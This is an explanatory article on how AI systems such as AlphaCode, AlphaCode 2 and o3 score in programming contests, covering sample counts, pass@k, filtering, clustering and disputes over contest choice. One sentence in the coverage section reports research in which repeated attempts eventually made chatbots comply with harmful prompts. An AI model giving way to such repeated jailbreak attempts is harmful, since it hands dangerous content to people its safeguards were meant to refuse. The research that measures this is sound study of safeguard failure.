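# Competitive programming results and inference budgets, from AlphaCode to the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics

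## Contests, hidden tests and the different meanings of a budget

Competitive programming is a sport in which contestants write short programs to solve precisely stated problems in a limited time. An automatic judge runs each program on test data to decide whether it is correct. Three of the best-known venues are Codeforces, a website with weekly contests; the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary-school pupils; and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams. AI developers use these contests to measure how well language models reason and write code, because the verdicts are objective and the organisers write new problems for each contest.

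*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that performed at about the level of the median Codeforces contestant and could draw up to a million candidate programs per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 passed the gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with 1,024 candidates per problem. Although o3 achieved a much better result with about a thousandth of AlphaCode's maximum number of candidates, these counts alone don't establish that it cost less to run.

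The number of samples does not measure how much computation a system used, because some samples take more work than others. A sample is one complete attempt at a problem by a model, including any reasoning it writes before the code. AlphaCode's samples contained only code and were limited to 768 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An o3 sample contains a long chain of thought, during which the model can write a program, run it, find a fault and write another. OpenAI did not publish the length of those samples or the size of the model.

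A million AlphaCode samples at full length total 768 million tokens. If o3 wrote 100,000 tokens per sample (an invented figure), its 1,024 samples would total about 102 million, and the thousandfold gap in samples would become a 7.5-fold gap in tokens. If each o3 token also took eight times as much compute to produce, the two systems would use about the same amount of compute.

### What a contest problem asks for

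Li and colleagues use the Codeforces problem Backspace as their example. The input is two strings, s and t. Someone types s one character at a time, but may press Backspace instead of typing any given character. Pressing Backspace deletes the last remaining character. The program must print whether t can be the result. The strings can be up to 100,000 characters long, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

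The problem statement for Backspace includes four worked cases, called the public tests, with strings of at most six characters. A brute-force program could try every possible choice of keystrokes to replace. Six characters give only 64 choices, so it would pass all four tests instantly, but for 100,000 characters the number of choices has more than 30,000 digits. The hidden tests, which contestants never see during the contest, exist to catch such programs. Backspace has over a hundred of them, much longer and more demanding than the public ones. A correct solution compares the two strings backwards from their ends and needs only one pass.

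The two-second limit applies only to the submitted program's running time, so a model can reason for an hour while writing the program.

The meaning of a "solved" problem depends on how good the hidden tests are. When Li and colleagues built their research dataset, CodeContests, they manually checked one accepted program for each of 50 problems. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. After they generated more tests, for an average of 204 per problem, and dropped problems with poor test coverage, the share of wrong programs fell to 4%. Even so, 46% of accepted programs were wrong or too slow. A solve rate on a research dataset can therefore be higher than it would be under the real contest judge. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by collecting the organisers' own tests, about 60 per problem, from 72 olympiad contests.

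### Codeforces, the IOI and the ICPC World Finals

Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions. Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, set out its default rules in an early blog post, though individual rounds can depart from them. A round lasts two hours and has five problems. During the round, the judge runs submissions only on a small set of tests called pretests. It runs the main tests after the round ends. A problem loses 1/250 of its starting value every minute, and a contestant loses another 50 points for each earlier attempt at it. A contestant who solves a 500-point problem after 30 minutes, on the third attempt, gets 500 − 60 − 100 = 340 points. The score for a solved problem cannot fall below 30% of its starting value. There is no fixed limit on attempts.

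The IOI gives points for partial solutions. Under its 2025 rules, contestants get three problems on each of two days, with five hours per day. Each problem is worth 100 points, for a total of 600. The organisers divide every problem into subtasks with their own points. The early subtasks usually restrict the input, for example to short lists or small numbers. Zou and colleagues found that models do steadily worse on later subtasks.

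A submission's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in that subtask, so one failed test can reduce it to zero. But the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across all submissions, so two programs that both fail to solve the full problem can together earn a good score. In the rules' example, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, another earns 0 and 40, and the contestant gets 30 + 40 = 70.

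Each IOI contestant has 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes. After each submission, the judge shows the score on every subtask and, for a subtask not fully solved, the kind of error on one failing test. It never shows the test itself. Contestants can therefore use submissions to learn a little about the hidden tests as well as to score points.

Under the ICPC's World Finals rules (2026), teams of three students share one computer for five hours, with ten or more problems in recent years. The judges accept or reject each program and give no partial credit. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, then by total time. If a team eventually solves a problem, each rejected program adds 20 minutes to its time for that problem, though compilation errors add nothing. A team that solves a problem after 100 minutes and two rejections has 140 minutes added to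 its total time. The rules do not limit the number of wrong submissions.

### Why a model can make many attempts at once

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same problem therefore usually produce different programs, which sometimes take different approaches.

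Samples do not depend on one another, so a thousand machines can generate a thousand samples in roughly the time one machine takes to generate one. But within a sample, each token depends on the tokens before it, so extra machines cannot generate the end of a chain of thought before the beginning exists. Zou and colleagues call generating more samples parallel scaling, and doing more reasoning in each sample sequential scaling.

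### Five budgets

Developers choose how many samples to draw, and contest rules don't cover it. Human contestants have no close equivalent, because they may draft and repair a program many times before submitting, but they write one draft at a time. Reports of a sample count also need to specify whether it is per subtask or per problem. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, drew 5,000 samples for each subtask of the 2025 IOI. The contest had 39 subtasks across six problems, so this averages 32,500 samples per problem.

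The number of submissions is the budget that humans and machines share most directly. IOI rules limit everyone to 50. Codeforces and the ICPC impose only a penalty, so a developer who wants a human-like limit has to set one. Li and colleagues chose ten per problem and write the solve rate as n@k, for n submissions chosen from k samples, which reports the submission and sampling budgets separately. The same number of submissions can still give different advantages. El-Kishky and colleagues also gave the model ten attempts in their Codeforces simulations, but judged each on the full tests, whereas a human in the contest would have seen only the pretest results.

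The developer also decides how much a model can reason per sample, by setting a maximum number of tokens and often an "effort" level. Human contestants' thinking is limited by the contest's time limit instead. AlphaCode's limit was 768 tokens, while Samadi and colleagues let the open model gpt-oss-120b write up to 120,000. Zou and colleagues found that switching this same model to high reasoning effort raised the share of human contestants it beat from 60% to 73%.

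Contest rules set the same time limit for everyone, but five hours in a data centre allow far more computation than five hours on one workstation. OpenAI's entry at the 2025 IOI kept to the five-hour limit and the 50 submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). At that year's ICPC World Finals, Google DeepMind's Gemini model worked under the same five-hour limit as the student teams, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). Human contestants get one computer each at the IOI and one per team at the ICPC. Neither account gives a limit on the machines behind the AI entries.

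More hardware lets a system do more computing within a contest's time limit. To test AlphaCode, Li and colleagues simulated each Codeforces contest with 7,500 of Google's AI chips running throughout. They also calculated AlphaCode's rank with the smallest and largest possible time penalties, to show how much it depended on the number of chips. On average, 48% of contestants would have finished ahead of it in the best case and 77% in the worst. For o3, El-Kishky and colleagues point out that a large enough cluster could finish in only slightly more time than the longest single sample takes. They chose not to give the model that advantage, and gave each problem it solved the median score of the humans who had solved it with the same number of failed attempts.

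Sceptics usually want to know the total compute, or the money needed to pay for it. Developers set this budget themselves and disclose it less than any other. It is roughly the number of samples, times the tokens in each, times the compute or money needed per token, which rises with the size of the model. Choosing what to submit can add a lot to the total. Samadi and colleagues used about 7.3 billion tokens to write their samples and another 7.3 billion to rank them. They also note that OpenAI has not disclosed this budget for its 2025 IOI result.

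### One problem, five changes

An invented problem shows how these budgets differ. Given a list of up to a million whole numbers, a program must report whether any two add up to zero. Comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, far too many for a one-second limit. Sorting the list first makes the search quick.

A developer draws 100 samples of 6,000 tokens each, using ten machines that each generate 100 tokens per second. One sample takes a minute, and the batch takes ten minutes. Each machine costs ten cents a minute, so the batch costs $10. Thirty of the programs pass the public tests, but 27 of those compare every pair and will run out of time on the hidden tests. The other three sort the list and are correct. The contest allows ten submissions. If the developer picks ten of the thirty at random, the chance that at least one is correct is 72%.

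Each row below the starting point changes one budget and leaves the other four alone.

| What the developer or the contest changes | Samples | Submissions | Tokens per sample | Elapsed time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 6,000 | 10 min | $10 |
| Smaller model, twice as fast, writes more samples | **200** | 10 | 6,000 | 10 min | $10 |
| Contest accepts more submissions | 100 | **50** | 6,000 | 10 min | $10 |
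| Smaller model, twice as fast, reasons for longer | 100 | 10 | **12,000** | 10 min | $10 |
| 100 machines instead of 10 | 100 | 10 | 6,000 | **1 min** | $10 |
| Larger model, half as fast, on 20 machines | 100 | 10 | 6,000 | 10 min | **$20** |

With 50 submissions, the developer can submit all thirty programs and is certain to solve the problem, even though the model has not improved and has written no more programs. With 100 machines, the answer comes sooner but the chance of solving the problem stays at 72%. With the original model, either taking more samples or reasoning for longer would have doubled the cost. The bill stays at $10 only because the developer has switched to a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and whether that helps depends on how much worse the smaller model is.

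Suppose that six of the larger model's thirty surviving programs sort the list, instead of three. The chance of success rises to 93% with the same number of samples, tokens and submissions. The individual samples are better, but they also cost twice as much.

Several things changed at once between AlphaCode's Codeforces contests and o3's IOI result. The number of samples fell about a thousandfold, submissions rose from ten to 50, o3 used a long chain of thought where AlphaCode had none, and the contest was a different one, with partial credit. Making sense of the progress requires separating the effect of each budget on a fixed model from the effect of better models at fixed budgets.

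## Coverage: AlphaCode and the chance that one of many samples is right

Drawing more samples from a fixed model raises the chance that at least one is correct, but does not make any single sample better. A short formula gives that chance and explains most of the shape of AlphaCode's results.

### The chance for one problem

Suppose a model has probability p of writing a correct program for a given problem in one sample. A sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

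1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's coverage, or pass@k, on a problem is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each independent sample has a 1% chance of being correct, coverage is 63% with 100 samples and 95% with 300. More generally, if that chance is a small number p, it takes about 1/p samples to reach 63% coverage and 3/p to reach 95%.

The value of p can vary a lot even among easy exercises. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 short Python exercises. The paper includes three of them, for which the probability that a single sample was correct was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, Codex would almost certainly solve the first two and would have a 39% chance of solving the third. Across all 164 exercises, it solved 28.8% with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

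Coverage on a set of problems is the average of the coverage on each. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that on a single problem pass@k adds no information, since it can be calculated from pass@1. On a set of problems, it can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. For example, a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the others scores 10% with one sample, and so does a model with a 10% chance on every problem. With 50 samples, the first still scores 10%, while the second scores 99.5%.

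### Estimating coverage, and limiting submissions

Developers don't know p, so they draw N samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k from those counts. Chen and colleagues show that putting c/N into the formula in place of p gives a biased estimate. For example, if p is 1/2, the true pass@2 is 75%. A developer who draws two samples will find none correct a quarter of the time, one correct half the time and two correct a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, so its average estimate is 62.5%.

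The unbiased estimate is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every group of k samples that the developer could pick from the N, and the numerator counts the groups with no correct sample. The estimate is the share of groups that contain at least one. In the example, when one of the two samples is correct, the only possible pair contains it, so the estimate is 100% instead of 75%, and the average comes out at the true 75%. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per exercise to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

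The estimate does not exist for k larger than N, and *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that no other formula can fix this without extra assumptions, however many problems the benchmark has. If 1,000 samples on a problem are all wrong, p could be zero, or it could easily be 1/10,000. Drawing 100,000 samples would certainly fail in the first case and almost certainly succeed in the second. So a coverage curve is solid evidence only up to the number of samples the developer drew.

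Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct sample. A contest entrant cannot submit a million programs, which is why Li and colleagues report n@k, where the system submits only n of its k samples. Pass@k is the special case k@k, and no way of choosing can beat it. If e of the k samples pass the public tests, s of those are correct, and the system submits n of the e at random, its chance of solving the problem is

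1 − C(e − s, n) / C(e, n)

For the invented list problem, with e = 30, s = 3 and n = 10, this gives the 72% stated there. To get stable figures, Li and colleagues usually drew more than k samples, took many random subsets of size k, and averaged the results.

### Why solve rates rise with the logarithm of the sample count

The table covers three hypothetical problems, on which a model has p = 1/100, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000. It gives the chance of solving each one and the expected number solved, which is the sum of the three chances.

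| Samples per problem | p = 1/100 | p = 1/10,000 | p = 1/1,000,000 | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 1.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 2.63 |
| 100,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |

Between 100 and 1,000,000 samples, every hundredfold increase adds one solved problem, which gives a roughly straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. This line is the sum of three curves that are not straight themselves. The chance of solving each problem rises from about 10% to 95% as the samples increase thirtyfold, but these rises happen at very different sample counts.

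The pattern holds only if the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over orders of magnitude. If all three problems had p = 1/100, the first thousand of a million samples would almost certainly solve them all, and the other 999,000 would be wasted.

It also means that an average success rate predicts coverage poorly. The average p of the three problems is about 1/300. With that average, the formula predicts 0.86 problems solved with 100 samples and all three with 10,000, but the true figures are 0.64 and 1.64. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that a calculation of this kind gives only an upper bound when samples are correlated. Samples on the same problem are correlated in this sense because they share its difficulty, so if the first hundred fail, the next hundred probably will too.

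Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the explanation on real data, including results from the small open Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over problems improved slowly. They also proved that, with independent attempts, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) at large k only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), which means the set must include enough very hard problems.

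The smaller b is, the more samples it takes to reduce the unsolved share. With b = 0.3, each halving of that share takes ten times as many samples. As b approaches zero, the curve approaches the straight line of the three-problem example.

The shape of an average curve can't prove this explanation, though, because *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives such curves from either a mix of easy and difficult problems or a particular kind of correlation between attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues' problem-by-problem measurements are better evidence, at least for the models and tasks they studied.

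Coverage stops rising with more samples when p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is zero or negligible. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from several open models on CodeContests. The share of problems solved by Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. All eight Pythia models stayed at 0%, which the researchers suggest may be because their training included less code. In theory, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem, but in practice p can also be exactly zero. For example, AlphaCode could not solve a problem whose shortest solution exceeds its limit of 768 tokens, however many samples it drew.

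Coverage also stops rising once every problem has been solved. Schaeffer and colleagues studied repeated attempts to get chatbots to comply with 159 harmful prompts. For most models the success rate grew slowly, but for Llama 3 8B it rose faster than any power law, because the attack worked on every prompt within the attempts allowed. In the table, the last hundredfold increase adds only the remaining 0.37 of a problem.

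### From a million samples to ten submissions

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. Li and colleagues trained models ranging from 300 million to 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained them first on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on the 13,328 training problems in CodeContests, which included both correct and incorrect human solutions. All the training data was older than the problems used for testing.

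In training, each problem statement came with a header giving the difficulty rating, tags such as "greedy" or "number theory", the programming language, and whether the solution was correct. Contestants don't see ratings or tags during a contest, so AlphaCode filled them in at random for every sample, with ratings between 800 and 3,500 and tags from the 50 most popular. The header specified Python for half the samples and C++ for the other half, and always specified a correct solution.

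One Codeforces problem shows the effect of the tags. Given a prime number P, the program must find two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. A program could search for them, but 2 and P − 1 always work, since both leave a remainder of 1. A model produced 9 correct programs in 2,048 samples with the tag "brute force" and 29 with "number theory".

Varying the tags at random worked at least as well as using the true ones. With 1,024 samples and ten submissions, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of problems when it got new random tags for every sample and 13.3% with the true tags. It solved 11.9% when one random set was kept for the whole problem, where a bad set can ruin every sample.

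Developers can also get more varied samples by raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. Chen and colleagues found that one Codex model did best at temperature 0.2 with a single sample and 0.8 with 100, because coverage depends only on the best sample. AlphaCode was less sensitive to temperature, and Li and colleagues used the same temperature for all sample counts.

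AlphaCode filtered its samples by running every program on the public tests and discarding those that failed, which removed over 99% of them. When the 41-billion-parameter model drew a million samples per problem, an average of 0.73%, or about 7,300 programs, passed. Tens of thousands passed for some problems, but none passed for 8% of problems.

Many of the programs that survived filtering were the same solution written in different ways, and submitting several of those would waste attempts. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write new test inputs from the problem statement. AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and grouped programs that gave identical outputs, a method known as behavioural clustering. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, and even an invalid input can help tell two programs apart.

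AlphaCode submitted up to ten programs, one from each group, starting with the largest group. If there were fewer than ten groups, it went back to the largest and took another program from each. Li and colleagues found that starting with the largest groups worked best, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

### What more samples and a larger model added

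The table gives the share of the 117 CodeContests validation problems that AlphaCode solved with ten submissions each.

| Model and selection | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, filtering only | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 41 billion parameters, filtering only | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion parameters, filtering and clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

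The best score, 34.2%, is 40 of 117 problems. With clustering, the first two tenfold increases in samples added 5.2 and 5.6 percentage points, and the last added 2.4, or about three problems. On the separate test set of 165 newer problems, the same system scored 16.4% with 1,000 samples, 25.4% with 10,000 and 29.6% with 100,000.

Without clustering, the two models have the same solve rate at 1,000 samples, and the larger one does better with more. Li and colleagues found that across the model sizes they tested, larger models' solve rates rose faster as samples were added. The 41-billion-parameter model needs about 340,000 samples to match the smaller model's result with a million, based on interpolation between the larger model's last two data points. Each of its samples takes more computation, but Li and colleagues found that with a large enough budget, larger models do better even at equal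 sampling compute.

In Brown and colleagues' data, by contrast, models of different sizes in one family trace S-shaped curves with the same slope, shifted sideways, so that a better model reaches each score with fewer samples. The two findings may well be compatible. An S-curve starts almost flat and then steepens, and AlphaCode's scores all lie in the lower part of such a curve. Over the same range of sample counts, a model that is further along will therefore show a steeper curve.

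The benefit of drawing more samples depends on filtering them. When Li and colleagues submitted ten samples at random without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat no matter how many samples they drew. This is expected, since picking ten at random from a million is equivalent to drawing only ten.

Filtering helps a great deal, but for a given problem its benefit eventually stops growing as more samples are drawn. Suppose that one sample in 10,000 is correct and one in 100 passes the public tests. With a million samples, coverage is already practically 100%, and filtering leaves 10,000 survivors, 100 of them correct. Ten random picks from the survivors have a 9.6% chance of including a correct one, compared with 0.1% without the filter. A hundred million samples would leave a hundred times as many survivors, but still only 1% would be correct, so the chance would still be 9.6%.

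Clustering can do better here if the 100 correct programs form one of the ten largest groups. It fails if ten common mistakes each produce a larger group. It can also fail if the generated inputs are too small to expose slow programs, which are then grouped with the fast ones.

The selection gap is the difference between pass@k and the score with a limited number of submissions. Li and colleagues report that it remained large even after clustering. It also widened at high sample counts, where pass@k kept rising almost in a straight line while the ten-submission curve bent down slightly. The gap can be much larger when there are no public tests to filter with. On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of a Llama model from 82.9% to 98.4% by taking 10,000 samples instead of 100, but the best result from the usual methods of picking one answer rose only from 40.5% to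 41.4%.

### Ten Codeforces contests in December 2021

CodeContests has imperfect tests and no human opponents, so Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode on Codeforces itself. They took all ten contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 with more than 5,000 participants, and submitted AlphaCode's programs to the site's judge after the contests ended. The system pooled equal numbers of samples from the 9- and 41-billion-parameter models, a combination that had reached 35.5% on the validation set with a million samples.

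With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, meaning that 54.3% of contestants did better. Li and colleagues estimated its Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. They suspect the rating looks better than the contest rank because stronger contestants compete more often. Mirzayanov, quoted in DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), put AlphaCode at the level of "a promising new competitor".

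These averages rest on few solved problems. Li and colleagues ran the evaluation three times, and the per-problem results in their appendix add up to 15, 18 and 17 problems solved across the ten contests, most of them the easiest in their round. About five of the solved problems allow several correct outputs. For these, the researchers replaced the example output with the one most human solutions give, which made filtering easier for AlphaCode.

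The ranks were also noisy. The average rank was 60.3% in the first run, 50.8% in the second and 51.9% in the third, although the second and third runs only reshuffled the first run's samples and repeated the clustering. In one contest, AlphaCode solved exactly one problem in every run. In the first run it did so after ten minutes and four wrong submissions, and ranked in the top 91%. In the second it took two minutes, with no wrong submissions, and ranked in the top 47%. New samples or newly trained models might have added more variation.

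In the second and third runs, Li and colleagues also let AlphaCode make more than ten submissions, which the contest rules allow with penalties. Its average rank in those runs improved from about the top 51.4% under the ten-submission limit to the top 48.8% without it, a gain of some 2.5 points. Submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. Comparing 48.8% with the earlier figure of 54.3% overstates the benefit of extra submissions, because the 54.3% includes the poor first run.

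Allowing more than 10 submissions per problem raised the number of problems AlphaCode solved from 18 to 20 in one run and from 17 to 22 in the other. The average was 28.8 submissions per solved problem, but five of the 42 solutions took between 92 and 360 submissions each and made up about 90% of the total. One of those five solved the hardest problem AlphaCode managed, rated 1800.

### How many samples the Codeforces runs used

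Later papers give different figures for the number of samples AlphaCode generated. A chart in Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) labels the original system "1M samples". Per problem, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives "up to a million", and the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) gives "millions".

The figure of a million samples comes from the AlphaCode paper's experiments on the validation set. For the contests, the paper's appendix gives the number of chips, 7,500 of two types, but not the number of samples. AlphaCode submitted programs for each problem in three batches, each sent when enough programs had passed the public tests or a set share of the time had gone by, so the schedule did not depend on a fixed sample count.

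Nobody has published a count of the samples drawn in the contest runs, but a million per problem is probably the right order of magnitude. Li and colleagues measured 4.74 samples per second on one chip for a model with 1.15 billion parameters. If speed falls in proportion to model size, and all 7,500 chips were as fast as the one in that test, the two larger models would produce about 12 million samples in two hours, or about two million per problem in a contest with six problems.

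The easiest problems needed far fewer samples. The appendix lists several correct submissions at two minutes into the contest, and AlphaCode's schedule included two minutes for clustering. That leaves less than a minute for sampling, enough for roughly 100,000 samples across all the contest's problems.

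## Sample efficiency: AlphaCode 2 and the same score from fewer samples

In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2, which matched AlphaCode's solve rate with about 100 samples per problem instead of a million. Google DeepMind called it over 10,000 times more sample efficient, a figure that doesn't account for the compute each sample takes.

### Samples, scores and compute

If system A needs k_A samples per problem to reach a given solve rate and system B needs k_B, then B is k_A / k_B times as sample efficient as A at that solve rate. In *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026), for example, a new search method solved about 30% of 300 coding problems with 50 sampled programs per problem. Two older methods needed about 100, so the new method was about twice as sample efficient.

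The ratio can depend on the problems. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) counts the samples a model needs to reach 50% coverage on AIME, a mathematics contest. On the 2024 problems, the original model needed 64 samples and a version trained with the paper's method needed 8, an eightfold gain. On the 2025 problems, they needed 256 and 64, a fourfold gain. A version trained with a standard method did not reach 50% on the 2025 problems within 256 samples, so its ratio is unknown.

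Developers can also compare scores at an equal number of samples. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions, then with reinforcement learning. On the 2025 IOI problems, training raised its score with one sample by 161 points, from 130 to 291 out of 600. With 200 samples, counting the best result on each subtask, the score rose by 189 points, from 272 to 461. One sample from the trained model scored higher than 200 from the original, so at 272 points the trained model is at least 200 times as sample-efficient.

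*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar term, "sampling efficiency gap", for a different quantity, the difference in percentage points between a trained model's score with one sample and the original model's coverage with 256. This gap stayed above 40 points for all the reinforcement learning methods compared.

Compute efficiency takes the cost of each sample into account:

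compute saving = sample efficiency ÷ relative cost of a sample

*The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) measured the compute needed per sample for Meta's Code Llama models. A sample from the 70-billion-parameter version takes 10.4 times as much compute as one from the 7-billion version. If the larger model needed one sample where the smaller needed five, it would be five times as sample efficient but would use about twice the compute.

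In these experiments, larger models had higher coverage at an equal number of samples. At equal compute, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did better than the two larger ones on two sets of short exercises. On harder, competition-level problems, the 13-billion model roughly matched the 70-billion one at equal compute, while the 7-billion model fell slightly behind at larger budgets. These results depend on having tests that can identify a correct program. Without tests, ranking the small model's samples and choosing one worked less well than taking a single output from a larger model.

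### How AlphaCode 2 chose ten programs from a million

AlphaCode 2 kept AlphaCode's basic procedure of sampling, filtering and clustering, but used new models. Its developers started with Gemini Pro, the middle of three sizes of Google's general-purpose Gemini model, and fine-tuned it twice. The first round used about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human-written programs. The second used a higher-quality dataset that they did not describe. Both rounds used a training objective called GOLD, which gives more weight to solutions to which the model already assigns a high probability, so it does not have to learn to imitate every solution in the data.

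The developers varied the training settings to produce a family of models, and divided the samples equally among them to get more varied programs. Each sample also had a random temperature and, as in AlphaCode, random tags and a random difficulty rating. All the samples were in C++, because the developers found that C++ samples were better than Python ones.

With a million samples per problem, running the programs on the public tests removed about 95% and left an average of 50,000. AlphaCode 2 clustered the remaining programs as AlphaCode had, but kept only the ten largest clusters. A second fine-tuned Gemini Pro model then scored each program in those clusters from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be correct, and the system submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster. The scoring could help when a cluster contained both fast and slow programs.

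### Results on 77 problems

Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 12 Codeforces contests with more than 8,000 participants each. With a million samples and at most ten submissions per problem, it solved 43% of the 77 problems, while AlphaCode solved 25%. The developers estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of contestants on average, compared with 46% for AlphaCode. When human programmers specified extra conditions for the filter, AlphaCode 2 rose above the 90th percentile.

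Google DeepMind attributes much of the improvement to Gemini Pro. But the fine-tuning data, the sampling settings and the method of choosing submissions changed too, and the technical report has no experiments that separate their effects.

### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

AlphaCode 2's solve rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of samples, from about 25% with 100 samples to 43% with a million. That is an average of 4.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples. The middle rows of this table are estimates from a straight line between those two results.

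| Samples per problem | Solve rate | Problems solved, out of 77 | Samples for all 77 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 19 | 7,700 |
| 1,000 | 29.5% | 23 | 77,000 |
| 10,000 | 34% | 26 | 770,000 |
| 100,000 | 38.5% | 30 | 7.7 million |
| 1,000,000 | 43% | 33 | 77 million |

AlphaCode 2 matched AlphaCode's result with a ten-thousandth of the samples. Increasing the number of samples 10,000-fold, back to AlphaCode's level, raised its score by another 18 percentage points. That works out to about 400 samples for each of the first 19 problems solved and about 5.5 million for each of the next 14.

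The ratio is large partly because extra samples raise the score slowly. If each tenfold increase in samples had added nine points instead of 4.5, the same 18-point gain at a million samples would have given a ratio of only 100.

A flat curve also makes the ratio sensitive to small changes in the results. One problem out of 77 is 1.3 percentage points, which is about the gain from nearly doubling the samples. If AlphaCode had solved two more problems, AlphaCode 2 would have needed about 370 samples to match it, and the ratio would have been about 2,700. The estimate also applies only at a solve rate of about 25%. Nobody has tested whether AlphaCode could reach 43%, or how many samples it would need.

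About 5% of AlphaCode 2's samples passed the public tests, compared with 0.73% of samples from AlphaCode's largest model on an earlier set of problems. That is only a sevenfold difference, so the ratio of 10,000 doesn't mean that an average sample was that much more likely to be correct. However, average success rates are a poor guide to coverage.

Choosing which programs to submit probably accounts for part of the ratio as well. If 5% of 100 samples pass the public tests, about five remain, and the system can submit them all. AlphaCode, with a million samples, had a large selection gap. Comparing coverage alone would therefore probably give a ratio below 10,000.

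### Objections from Codeforces users

Chilli, a Codeforces user, found AlphaCode 2's accounts on the site and used its public submissions to reconstruct its results on 11 of the 12 contests. The reconstruction also gave a solve rate of 43%, with a rating of about 1650.

Chilli was mainly concerned about the choice of contests. Eleven of the 12 were Division 2 rounds, which are for lower-rated contestants, and one was a combined round for both divisions. Google's *Gemini* report (2023) describes them only as contests "from division 1 and 2". The evaluations mostly took place in October and November 2023, but the latest contest was from June, and the developers skipped at least one contest in the period without explaining why. Codeforces also declared one of the contests unrated partway through, which may have led many human contestants to stop trying.

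AlphaCode 2 solved few hard problems. Chilli found only five solved problems with difficulty ratings above 1600. The hardest was rated 3200 and the next hardest 2200. The system also failed on a problem rated 1200 despite many attempts, perhaps because the problem's public tests were too weak to filter out wrong programs.

These objections weaken the 85th-percentile result more than the comparison with AlphaCode, because both systems faced the same problems. A harder set could still have given a different ratio. Chilli also noticed that the developers had tested repeatedly on the same 12 contests. This could have let them tune the system to those problems, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

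The problem rated 3200 drew the most suspicion. Google had featured it in a promotional video, and Codeforces users noticed that AlphaCode 2's program closely resembled the published solution, which had been online for months. The team replied that the fine-tuning data ended before the contest and that searches of the training data had found neither the problem nor its solution. They also said the model's success rate on it was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems it had trained on. This is good evidence against simple memorisation, but outsiders could not check the training data.

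If that one problem leaked, the solve rate without it would still be about 42%, so the result would barely change. Leakage of many problems would matter more, and it could have helped only AlphaCode 2, since AlphaCode's training data ended in 2021. For its later Codeforces tests, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* used Division 1 contests held after o3's training data ended and searched for signs that the model had seen the problems.

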